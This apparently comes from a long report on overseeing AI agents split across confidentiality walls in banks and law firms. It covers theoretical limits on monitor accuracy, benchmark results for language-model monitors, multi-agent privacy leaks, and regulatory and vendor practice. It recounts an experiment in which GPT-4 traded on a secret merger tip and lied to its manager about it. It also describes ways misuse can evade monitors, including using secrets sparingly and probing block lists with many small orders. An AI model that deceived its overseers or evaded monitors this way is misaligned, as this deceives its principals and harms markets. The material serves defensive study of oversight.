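In the German trading data, main lenders and other banks differ by 6.2 percentage points in how often their trades around material unscheduled news fit the suspicious pattern. If an overseer knows only whether one such trade fits the pattern, TV is therefore 0.062, and no method can tell a main lender's trade from another bank's with a balanced accuracy above 53.1%.

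The proof does not depend on how the monitor works. If TV is 0, even the most capable AI model scores 50%, and the only way to improve that score is to show the model different information.

A single record can be evidence of interference even if it cannot prove it. For any trading log, one can imagine both an honest agent and a dishonest one that would have produced it. But if dishonest agents produce such logs much more often, a monitor can do far better than chance at telling them apart. Xu stresses that being unable to prove interference from a single record is different from having a total variation distance (TV) of 0.

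The limit applies to one specified kind of misuse, but real wrongdoers can choose among many. A trader who knows what the monitor looks for can make dishonest trading resemble honest trading, which lowers TV. The German lenders' habit of splitting suspicious positions into many small trades would have had the same effect, whatever their reason for it.

### Where a monitor's errors come from

Most monitors perform worse than the limit. Xu divides the shortfall from a perfect score into parts that have different remedies. Let TV* be the largest difference that any monitor with a given amount of background knowledge could exploit. It can't be larger than TV. Then:

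*1 − balanced accuracy = (½ − ½ TV) + ½ (TV − TV\*) + (½ + ½ TV\* − balanced accuracy)*

The first bracket cannot be determined from the records. The second term is the loss from information the monitor lacks, and the last bracket is the loss from evidence it could have used but didn't. Adding the terms on the right cancels everything except the left-hand side.

Suppose a monitor reads the trading agent's log, including the library pages the agent opened, and TV is 0.6. The best possible score is then 80%. A monitor that hasn't been told which page lists new valuation requests can score at most 70%, and the bank's actual monitor scores 60%. Of the 40 points it misses, 20 are due to evidence that isn't in the log, and the bank could recover them only by giving the monitor more records. Another 10 are lost because the monitor hasn't been told what the page is, and the bank could recover them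 by explaining it. The last 10 are due to evidence the monitor overlooked, and better instructions or a better model might recover them.

Xu's examples concern an assistant that serves several customers and may reveal one customer's data to another. If a customer asks for their delivery address and the assistant replies "O+", anyone can recognise a blood type, so a monitor that approves the reply has ignored usable evidence. In another test, the leaked value looks ordinary, and only someone with the test designer's list could recognise it as wrong. A monitor with the list would classify every reply correctly, but one with only general knowledge can do no better than chance, so its whole 50-point shortfall comes from lack of knowledge.

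The division between ignorance and oversight depends on what one assumes the monitor could be expected to know. A bank would have to settle that assumption before using the formula to decide whether to blame its monitor. It would also need to estimate TV, which Xu could calculate exactly because the test data were artificial.

### The two-agent bank in numbers

A simplified version of the bank example shows how much difference a second log can make. Suppose the bank follows *n* issuers (companies whose shares it can trade). For each issuer, D records whether the merger team has a secret deal and T records whether the trading desk buys the shares. Each is a fair coin toss. T is independent of D if the desk is honest, but if the desk misuses the secrets, it buys shares in exactly the issuers with deals, so T always equals D.

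A monitor that reads only the trading log sees *n* fair coin tosses, whether an honest desk tosses its own coins or a dishonest one copies the merger team's. The two distributions are identical, so the total variation distance between them is 0 and the monitor scores 50% for any *n*. The same is true of a monitor that reads only the list of deals.

A monitor that reads both T and D can compare them. A dishonest desk's T and D match for every issuer, while an honest desk's match for each issuer with probability ½ and for all *n* with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The best rule is to flag the desk only if T and D match for all *n* issuers. This catches all misuse and wrongly flags an honest desk with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so TV is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and the balanced accuracy is 1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

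| Issuers | Monitor sees one side | Monitor sees both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.95% |

Detection is harder than these figures suggest, because most companies aren't about to announce a deal. If 2% of issuers have deals, and an honest desk also buys 2% of issuers at random, most issuers match because they have no deal and the desk doesn't buy them. The monitor's accuracy with five issuers is then only 59%, and it needs 87 issuers to reach 98.4%.

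A careful wrongdoer would also use only some of the secrets. If the desk in the fair-coin example copies the merger team for one issuer in ten, on average, and trades honestly otherwise, the chance of a match rises from 50% to 55%. The best monitor then scores 54.7% with five issuers and would need about 650 issuers to reach 90%.

Even a high score can produce mostly false alarms. The five-issuer test wrongly flags one honest desk in 32. If one desk in a thousand misuses secrets, the test flags about 31 honest desks for each guilty one. An investigator can tolerate that if a second check takes little effort, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to shut down a desk automatically.

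The assumptions may also understate how useful a single log is in practice. A monitor that sees only one side fails completely only because the dishonest desk buys as often as the honest one. If misuse made the desk trade more, or at odd times, the trading log would contain some evidence. TV is exactly 0 only if using the secrets changes none of the desk's visible habits.

### Who receives the answer

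The monitor can reach these scores using only the match results, which show for each issuer whether T and D agree. The matches contain all the evidence of misuse, so someone who knows neither list can judge the desk as well as someone who knows both. A later section describes ways to compute the matches without revealing the lists.

Anyone who knows which shares the desk bought can work out the deals from the match results, because a match on a purchase means there is a deal and no match means there is none. Sending the results to the head of trading would reveal the merger team's entire list. They should go to someone who has neither that list nor the trading log.

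The bank can also limit the answer to whether all *n* issuers matched, which is all that the best rule uses in the fair-coin example. If the answer is no, a trader who learns it can rule out only the list of deals identical to the desk's purchases, which leaves 31 of 32 possible lists when there are five issuers. A yes reveals every deal, which would be new information to an honest desk that matched by luck but not to a desk that was copying the list.

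This protection depends on the overseer choosing which issuers to check. If the trading desk could request a check on one issuer at a time, it would learn from each answer whether that issuer had a deal.

### What a restriction gives away

If an overseer blocks purchases only when there is a deal, what the desk sees depends on the merger team's secret, which noninterference rules out. An overseer can satisfy noninterference if it reports only to people above the wall, but not if it also uses knowledge of secret deals to decide which trades to stop. The bank therefore has to decide how much it will reveal to stop a trade.

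Suppose a bank follows 1,000 issuers and has secret deals with 2% of them, or 20. If it restricts those 20 and no others, a trader who sees a company on the list knows that there is a deal. To disguise them, the bank could also restrict 3% of the other 980 companies, which is about 29. The chance that a listed company has a deal is then

*0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 40%*

This is much better than certainty, but the trader initially put the chance of a deal at 2%, so the listing is still strong evidence of one. The bank has also stopped its desk from trading 29 companies solely to hide which ones have deals. To bring the figure down to 10%, it would have to restrict about 180 companies that have no deal.

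The disguise also works less well against someone who is already suspicious. If a trader has heard a rumour and thinks there is a 20% chance of a deal, seeing the company on the list raises that to 89%. If the company is not on the list, the trader learns that the bank has no deal with it, because the bank restricts every real one. The bank can prevent that inference only by leaving some companies with real deals off the list and accepting that the desk may trade in them.

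The calculation assumes that the trader sees the list once and that the companies added as cover look like those with real deals. If the bank chose new cover companies every week, the real deals would stay on the list while most of the others disappeared. A company without a deal would have a 0.09% chance of appearing two weeks running, so a trader who saw the same name twice could be 96% sure of a deal. To prevent this, the bank would need to keep each cover company on the list for about as long as a real deal takes.

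The same arithmetic applies to trading limits at the German banks. The more often risk managers change the limits for ordinary reasons, the less traders can infer about a borrower's news from a cut.

AI agents could extract the information faster than people. A human trader who tried to buy a few shares in every company to see which orders the monitor blocked would need a lot of time and would look suspicious. A trading agent could submit 1,000 small orders in minutes. If the monitor blocked only purchases in companies with deals, the agent would learn the names of all 20, and it might do so without any bad intent, just by retrying failed orders.

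## Experiments with language models as monitors of partitioned work

Total variation distance (TV) limits how well any monitor can do, but a real monitor may do much worse. Researchers have measured this difference by planting leaks and harmful acts in transcripts and asking language models to find them. Most of these tests involve an AI service with many customers, or one agent on a long task, rather than a bank with two agents. The monitor's difficulty is similar, though, because the evidence it needs may be in a log or message it does not read.

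### Spotting one customer's data in another's session

In Xu's tests, a monitor had to block replies in which a shared AI assistant gave one customer another customer's details. The tests covered 40 kinds of detail, each with four equally plausible values. Nine models acted as monitors, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small Llama 3.1 8B.

When the leaked value was as plausible as the true one, TV was 0 and all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. Xu then made the leaks easier to detect, until every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that field scored 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Some gave nearly every session the same verdict.

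The models were told only that they were the privacy monitor of a shared service and had to decide whether each session was safe to release. When Xu added a rule to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field, the average score of the seven models in this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Their score on leaks that nobody could detect stayed near 50%, as the theory requires. So the models could often recognise a misplaced blood type once told what to look for. Xu could not explain the remaining 16-point shortfall.

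A bank might therefore improve its monitor with little effort by telling it that the research library's list of new requests can reveal deals. But the exact figures are a poor guide to monitors in late 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and a current model may well check the kind of value without being told. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though a comparison of only nine models could easily miss a moderate effect.

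### Running the session again

When a leaked value looks ordinary, the monitor needs something to compare it with, such as a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed.

Xu first asked the models to imagine the second run and compare it with the first. They scored 50.4%, no better than with the session alone. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, whereas a random guess among the four values would have matched 25% of the time. Usually they repeated the value they had been shown. When they imagined a different value, they should have blocked the session under the rule, but they did so in only 15% of cases.

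A monitor needs both the missing evidence and instructions for using it. A real second run raised the average to 65.8%, and adding an explicit rule for comparing the two runs raised it to 90.0%. When given the customer's true record, the models averaged 68.2% without a rule, and all six models in that test scored 100% with one.

The models also chose Xu's "cannot verify" option just 12.6% of the time in cases where it was the only correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B instead approved 98% of the leaks and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions, and a bank could easily mistake these verdicts for real findings.

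The method also worked when Xu applied it to a real bug in a language model server that could deliver one customer's stored answer to another. The models scored 51.0% on single sessions, 63.5% with a second run, and 92.6% with a second run and the rule.

Performance on other tasks was less predictable. When the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, five of the seven models did as well or better, but the other two lost up to 39 points. On a test for sycophancy, in which an assistant changes its verdict to suit the user's opinion, GPT-4o-mini scored 50% with the full method, compared with the high nineties on data leaks. A bank would have to test its monitor separately on each kind of misuse.

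### Missed leaks and false alarms

Because AI assistants often word the same answer differently, a monitor that compares two runs needs a rule for which differences matter. Xu compared a narrow rule, which counted only differences in the detail the customer had requested, with a broad rule, which counted any difference.

The narrow rule caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested detail and wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean sessions. But some replies also mentioned a second detail in passing, and the narrow rule caught only 1.4% of leaks in that detail. The broad rule caught 90.4% of these leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. GPT-4o applied the broad rule less literally and flagged 6% of clean sessions, but it missed 60% of the leaks in the second detail.

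If the bank reran its trading agent with and without the merger team's valuation request and compared only which shares the agent bought, it would miss a leak that affected only the size or timing of the orders. If it compared everything the agent wrote, it would probably find differences every time, even without a leak. More reruns would make the narrow comparison more reliable but would not reveal a leak in something the bank did not compare.

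### Catching harm spread over many steps

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi of the University of Oxford tested monitors on longer tasks. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent using software tools for a user. In some, the user pursues a harmful goal through requests that each look harmless. Others involve prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark also has harmless transcripts for comparison, and 1,644 in which the agent starts on a harmful series of tasks but refuses to continue.

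The 17 monitor set-ups differed in what they read and what they judged. Some read only the agent's latest message. Others read the whole conversation so far and judged either the intent behind all the tasks or just the agent's latest action. In one set-up, a model picked suspicious quotations from the conversation, and then a model scored them without seeing the rest. Another group read the user's messages and the tools' results but not the agent's replies. Three set-ups used ready-made safety classifiers.

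Pramod and colleagues measured how well each monitor ranked transcripts by suspicion. The ranking score is the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. They also measured how many harmful transcripts each monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

Their main addition was a measure of timing. A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that carries out the final goal. In one 72-message transcript, this period runs from message 25 to message 68.

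| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Many-step harm: ranking | Many-step harm: caught | Many-step harm: well timed | Prompt injection: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | Agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation | Intent of all tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| Whole conversation | Agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Selected quotations | Agent's conduct | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |
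| User messages and tool results | User's likely goal | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 0.511 |

*Results with the model Gemma 4 as monitor; from Pramod and colleagues.*

The overall scores were good despite the poor timing because a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript earned full credit. The monitor that judged the intent of all the tasks caught 96% of many-step harm, but its first flag was well timed in only 17% of cases. Almost all the badly timed flags were early. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. With thresholds set beforehand, Gemma's timing scores for many-step harm fell by about 12 points on average.

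However, many of the early flags were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparations for the harm and two on steps that were already harmful. Only one had no harmful content before it. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's messages, this monitor's timing score rose from 17% to 41%.

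Whether an early flag is useful depends on the response it triggers. If the bank's monitor stopped the advisory agent when it requested a valuation, that would interrupt lawful work on a deal before anyone had bought a share. If the monitor only notified the control room, an early flag would do little harm and might prompt someone to watch the trading desk.

The monitors also made mistakes when the agent refused. Monitors that judged the intent of all the tasks usually gave the refusal a suspicion score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because it named the suspected wrongdoing. Monitors that judged actions rarely reacted to the refusal itself, but most had already flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful.

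### When a monitor does better with less

Hu and Wang (2026) found in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that monitors of single messages missed harm that appeared only in the combined result, and that a wider view alone was not enough to reveal it. Pramod and colleagues mention earlier work by Arike and colleagues, which found that monitors "often do better when shown less". The two-step set-up with quotations, which comes from that work, had the best timing on many-step harm with Gemma 4 and ranked transcripts almost as well as the monitors that read everything.

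The prompt injection results suggest one reason why extra text can make a monitor less accurate. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it. Because the same alarming text appears in harmful and harmless transcripts, a monitor that judged the whole conversation had a ranking score of 0.521, close to guessing. Asking it to judge only the agent's latest action raised the score to 0.985, although it still read the whole conversation.

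These results count against simply giving an overseer every log, but they do not support restricting it to one message. For all nine models tested in both set-ups, the monitor that judged intent from the whole conversation ranked many-step harm better than the one that read only the latest message. The advantage of quotations varied by model. With Qwen 3.6, a monitor that read everything and judged the latest action had slightly better timing than the quotation method (51% against 48%) and a clearly better ranking score.

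A running summary may be more useful than a longer log. A 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, which Xu cites, examined harm spread over several changes to a software project. Giving monitors more of the project's history helped little. Adding a monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

In the quotation method, some model still has to read the whole conversation to choose the quotations. In a partitioned deployment, that model would be above the wall. The bank could let a less trusted monitor score the quotations only if they did not reveal the secret, but a quotation that proves misuse of a takeover plan will often reveal the takeover.

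The benchmark did not test several agents with separate logs, but Pramod and colleagues extend their definitions to that case. They point out that a monitor confined to one agent's log is then at as great a disadvantage as one that reads a single message. They suggest monitoring the agent that assigns tasks to the others, because its log contains every request, but the two-agent bank has no such agent.

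### Private facts from harmless answers

Privacy researchers study the same way of combining evidence, but as a threat. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table of data that is not sensitive by itself. In one, an agent holds customers' names, another holds records of what each customer bought, and another holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all of them can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

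In another scenario, about company travel, the questioner starts with a list of employees who flew to Honolulu, then asks other agents about payments, names and approvals. The combined answers identify Jane Smith in marketing, who travelled on a company voucher that a particular manager approved.

The snooper in these tests was the language model Qwen3-32B. The researchers gave it a correct plan for which questions to ask, so the results show how well the agents protected their data from a well-informed snooper. Each sensitive question had a harmless counterpart that also required answers from several agents, so an agent could not do well by refusing everything.

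Patil and colleagues tested two main defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, an agent considers the series of questions so far, estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to learn, and refuses if the aim seems harmful. In the consensus defence, the agents share their records of what the questioner asked and what they answered, then vote on each new question, and any one agent can block it.

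| Model running the agents | Step-by-step reasoning only | Theory of mind | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 / 68.9 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 86.5 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1 / 65.9 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 89.9 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 94.2 / 61.6 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

*Percentage of sensitive cases blocked / percentage of harmless cases answered correctly; from Patil and colleagues.*

Theory of mind protected the data well but made the agents less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate on harmless cases fell from 65.9% to 52.9%. The consensus defence blocked slightly fewer sensitive cases than theory of mind, but the agents were no less useful than with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen agents given only a list of dangerous combinations succeeded in 76.4% of harmless cases, about six points more than with consensus, but blocked only 35.8% of sensitive ones.

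It is less clear that sharing records caused the improvement. In another test, a single agent voted several times and refused if any vote was to block. On the average of the two percentages, this matched consensus with Qwen and scored about three to four points lower with the other two models. With GPT-5, a single agent that had only the list of dangerous combinations and a record of past questions scored slightly higher than consensus, 78.0 against 77.2. The defences also depended on that list, and a bank could not list in advance every combination of facts that might reveal a deal.

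Pooling context helps an overseer detect cross-compartment harm, which is visible only when information from the compartments is combined. It also helps a snooper who needs to combine information to infer a secret. The shared record in the consensus defence contains the answers the snooper was trying to collect, so anyone who reads it can draw the same conclusion about John. The limit based on TV applies to both the overseer and the snooper. Records that make it easier to tell misuse from honest trading can also make it easier to tell whether the bank has a deal.

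A bank could send the combined record only to an overseer above the wall. Encrypted auditing, covered in a later section, is meant to give the overseer the answer without revealing the record.

The messages between agents may be the most sensitive records. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested 1,000 scenarios in which a coordinating agent gave tasks to others. Private data that the task did not require appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, but in the final output in only 27.2%. In about 42% of all runs, the data appeared only in internal messages or shared memory, where someone checking final outputs would have missed it. The figures for internal messages include data that never left the system, and the models were old, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an overseer who collects these messages to look for misuse is likely to collect a lot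 of private data too.

### The trading agent that acted on a tip

The 2023 British demonstration of a trading bot came from an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that they had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated company. GPT-4 received a tip about a secret merger, traded on it and hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. The survey *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (2024) treats the result as a warning about regulatory risk and recommends investigating such behaviour before using these agents in production.

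Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The trade was already in the transcript, so this tested only the concealment. The manager asked whether secret information had reached the agent before the announcement, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer over the true one. This preference rose by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen if the manager did not already know about the tip. The preference for lying therefore depended partly on whether the lie could work. The size of the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with a positively worded question and 8 with a negatively worded one.

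Explicitly telling the models to hide the source had a much larger effect than giving them a reason to do so, raising the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov argues that experiments of this kind cannot show that a model has a deceptive goal of its own, because the prompt supplies the role and the pressure, and the model may have learned the tactic from its training data. Whether the goal is the model's own matters if a bank wants to know who is to blame, but it matters less for detection, since the manager receives a false report either way.

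The experiment also made the overseer's job easier than it would be in a partitioned bank. The tip, the trade and the false report were all in one agent's transcript, so a monitor that read all of it had all the evidence. A monitor that read only the report to the manager would have missed the tip. In the two-agent bank, even the trading agent's complete log does not contain the secret.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) extends this kind of test to systems with several agents and to five areas, including finance and privacy. Agents that completed their tasks under pressure were often much worse at following the rules. Shortcuts were a particular problem in multi-agent workflows, similar to how people take less responsibility when others share it.

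### From staged tasks to real deployments

Harm is common in these tests but probably rare in a working bank. The Oxford monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the latest action caught 94% of harm carried out over many steps, while flagging up to 10% of harmless transcripts. If one real transcript in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor performed equally well, it would flag up to about 106 harmless transcripts for each harmful one it caught. Nobody in these experiments had to read so many alerts, so the results do not show how many real cases a tired compliance team would dismiss.

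Planted harm can also give accidental clues to a monitor. In the first version of Xu's test, the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the request. Two leading language models had approved all 40 kinds of detail in that version. Correcting the fault overturned three of Xu's findings. In the Oxford benchmark, one Gemma model wrote all the new agent messages and tool results, and language models decided where the harm began. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same starting message in 67.5% of them.

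The wrongdoers in most of these tests also did not adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues say that a good score suggests a monitor will catch unintentional breaches but is no evidence that it will catch a deliberate opponent. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which proposes guardrails for multi-agent systems, warns that its benchmark results do not show that arbitrary deployments are safe, partly because the policies a guardrail enforces may be incomplete.

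Records of real agents avoid some of these problems. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of activity by two fleets of trading agents and traces users' instructions through the agents to the trades. It describes behavior that a staged test might not include, such as how the agents followed one another into trades. But researchers studying such records do not know how many trades misused a secret, so they cannot calculate how many a monitor missed.

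## What AI systems in use let their overseers see

Outside an experiment, an overseer can read only what the software records and the firm's rules let them open. A bank or law firm keeps some records of its agents' work. The company that runs the AI model may keep others, because the agents send it every request, including requests from both sides of a confidentiality wall.

### What regulators ask banks to record

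The regulator FINRA applies its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping to AI. Its December 2025 guidance, *GenAI*, suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs regularly. It also suggests that firms that use agents consider how to monitor which systems an agent opens and how it handles data.

In January 2026, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, described six kinds of AI agent that brokers had begun to explore in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. One kind devises and carries out trading strategies, and another looks for insider trading and market manipulation. Ruppert added that the list created no new legal requirements.

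FINRA made more specific suggestions in its report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), they include narrow access for each agent, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggested keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A bank that followed this advice could not run the trading agent from the earlier example. A person would have to place each order, and the bank could ask that person what they knew, though the agent's recommendation might still depend on the secret.

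The 2027 report also covers event contracts, which pay out if the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. FINRA worries most that employees will trade them on MNPI. Some contracts pay $1 if a company's revenue reaches a set level, so an employee who had seen the unannounced figure could profit without trading the company's shares. A control room that compared its watch list only with share trades would miss such a trade.

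The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms on November 24, 2026 that they and their senior managers remain responsible for their AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). British rules make named managers personally responsible for parts of a firm's business and require them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) summarises a review that found these rules generally robust where AI supports human decisions, but left open how to apply them as AI systems act more independently. A manager responsible for both agents in the two-agent bank would need some way to learn what both had done, which would make that manager another executive above the wall.

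FINRA's 2025 guidance leaves each firm to decide who reads the logs. Michael and colleagues, the Skadden lawyers, suggest that a firm ask whether compliance staff can review its logged outputs and whether its surveillance can detect AI-informed trading in securities connected to restricted information. To detect such trading, the reviewer must know which information is restricted and which trades an agent influenced, and in most banks only the control room could know both.

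Michael and colleagues also explain how these records could matter in court. Insider trading generally requires an intent to deceive, and they expect the SEC to look for it in the people around the model. The SEC could examine how staff approved the data sources, whether anyone knew that the data included MNPI, and who reviewed the outputs. If an employee knowingly gave a trading model access to a confidential deal, the SEC might use that employee's knowledge to establish intent. A record of how the model reached its decision could help a firm show that the confidential information played no part, but it would help less where the law requires only that the trader possessed the information.

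Their advice on data would also help overseers. They recommend an inventory of restricted datasets showing the source, the permitted uses, the securities affected, who may open the data and when the firm received it. Surveillance staff can use the date to estimate when a secret has gone stale. The list of affected securities should probably extend beyond the company that supplied the information, to help catch "shadow trading". This is when someone uses a secret about one company to trade shares in another whose price tends to move with it.

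### What bar associations ask of law firms

The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, in July 2024. It advised lawyers to review an AI tool's terms of use and privacy policy thoroughly and to get the client's informed consent in some cases, according to Foley & Lardner's *ABA says lawyers must understand AI*. It also said firms should set clear policies, train their staff and monitor compliance. The ABA warned that a tool that learns from what lawyers type into it may reveal one client's information to lawyers working for another, even if only one firm uses the tool.

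Many state bars have issued their own guidance. Internet For Lawyers (2026), which lists this guidance, identifies competence, confidentiality and checking AI outputs as common themes. Most of the guidance concerns lawyers who use a chatbot to review or draft documents. It gives little help with an agent that works through a client's files alone for several days.

The ABA uses "monitoring compliance" to mean checking how a firm's lawyers use their tools. This does not clearly authorise anyone to search several clients' files for wrongdoing, and the confidentiality rules described earlier contain only a narrow exception for detecting conflicts.

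### How legal software confines an agent to one matter

*Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026), published by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, describes in some detail how a confidentiality wall should work for agents. It notes that a junior lawyer may review 30 to 50 documents a day, few enough for a supervisor to notice a problem, while an agent can process hundreds in minutes. The agent's supervisor sees the finished work but not every document behind it, so the software has to enforce the wall.

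In Pereyra's design, an agent works inside one legal matter. If a lawyer asks it to look for unusual promises in a draft contract for the sale of a company, it can open only the documents, conversations and drafts that belong to that matter. The design takes the matter's walls from the systems the firm already uses to check for conflicts of interest and store documents, so nobody has to maintain a separate list for the AI.

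If the agent finds a document and can't confirm that it belongs to the matter, it skips the document and reports the uncertainty. Ordinary document systems often open the file anyway and log the access for later review. That is tolerable for a person, who may notice that the file is the wrong one and stop, but an agent would use whatever it found. Under the stricter rule, however, the agent's review could miss a misfiled contract.

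The agent may work on the sale for weeks and store what it reads in memory. If the firm later assigned it to a matter on the other side of a confidentiality wall, it would still have that memory and would use it, whereas a lawyer in that position would be expected to decline the work. The agent's memory of the sale therefore has to stay with that matter.

The software must also log each retrieval, each session and the material given to the model, so that the firm can prove to a court that the agent saw nothing behind the wall. A firm would need this technical evidence under *Bolkiah*, where sworn statements from KPMG's staff were not enough.

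Pereyra describes what such a system should do but reports no tests of Harvey's. Two companies that sell the walls are more open about what can go wrong, though both also sell products to fix it. iManage's *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?*, written in mid-2026, describes a product that sets barriers for a matter, client or team and passes them on to connected systems. But users of some AI tools can upload walled documents to a folder, or "vault", and then share it with a colleague who is not allowed to see them.

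Most agents inherit the permissions of whoever starts them, according to iManage. This works badly when an agent starts automatically, for example when someone tags a document as ready for signature. It would also be a problem if an overseer above the wall started an agent, because the agent could inherit access to both sides.

The agents are also hard to keep track of. A senior figure at one global organisation told iManage that staff there had created thousands of them within months. iManage also reports that 36% of the organisations piloting AI had already experienced a data leak or compliance issue. That figure combines many kinds of problem, so it isn't a rate of barrier failures.

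Intapp's *The three hidden gaps in your ethical walls* describes failures in coverage, timing and logging. A firm may enforce a wall in its case-management system but not in its email, and an agent that searches both will find the secret in the email. An agent may also start work on a new matter after the conflict check but before every system has applied the wall.

The logging failure is the most serious for an overseer. When a document system refuses a lawyer access, it normally records the refusal. An AI tool may obey a wall without recording anything, so an empty log could mean either that the wall worked or that it had stopped working. Intapp suggests asking a test agent about a matter it should not be able to see and checking whether it finds anything. Intapp says few firms have done this, although it would be far better evidence than a description of the software.

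### Who may read several matters together

A log of the kind Pereyra describes could show that the agent on one matter never opened another client's file. But it would not reveal a fraud split between two matters, like the property developer Corran's in the earlier example, and Pereyra does not name anyone who would read both logs.

The iManage and Intapp products mainly control and record access. Without reading any documents, an administrator with a central view of those records could learn which agents had opened which matters, and so could catch an agent behaving like the lawyer on leave who allegedly opened another team's merger papers. The records would not be enough in the Corran case, because every access was allowed. Someone at the firm, probably its ethics counsel, would have to read both files, and nothing in these designs gives counsel a reason to do so.

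FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for the financial industry, goes further in its advice to banks. Its *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation* recommends separate memory, databases and encryption keys, and a table of which kinds of agent may communicate with each other. It also recommends logging all messages between agents and comparing security events across them. Since people could not read so many logs, FINOS suggests using other agents to monitor the logs.

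These monitoring agents would be above the wall, but FINOS treats them as a way to handle volume and does not discuss what secrets they would learn or whom they could tell. It is mainly concerned that a hacked or faulty agent could spread problems to other agents, so it separates agents by type and not by client. A bank could follow this guidance and still give the same database and encryption key to two copies of its advisory agent that work for rival bidders. To separate the copies, the bank would have to add its own rule for each deal.

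### What the model companies keep

If both agents in the two-agent bank use the same company's model, that company receives the valuation request on Monday morning and the trading agent's reasoning that afternoon. This puts the company above the bank's wall, whether or not anyone planned it. What it can detect depends on how long it keeps the data and which people or systems may look at it.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs can include the prompts and the model's responses. Approved customers can instead have "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep this content after processing a request.

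Even under a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them. Several features, including stored conversations and uploaded files, do not qualify for zero retention because they work by saving data. If an agent uses an outside company's tool, that company's terms apply to whatever the agent sends it. Anthropic likewise warns that its zero-retention agreement may not cover data that other websites handle during a web search. A bank could therefore sign a strict agreement and still have its data retained because its engineers chose a feature the agreement doesn't cover.

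In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' retention for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for organisations that had zero-retention arrangements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objected that the requirement overrode agreements customers had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out.

OpenAI responded in August by previewing Private Safety Processing, a system that checks related requests together without letting OpenAI staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' positions. On September 1, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented the announcement as a reversal under pressure from business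 customers.

By November the two companies offered the following arrangements for businesses:

| Arrangement | Where the content is kept | Who can review flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the alert |
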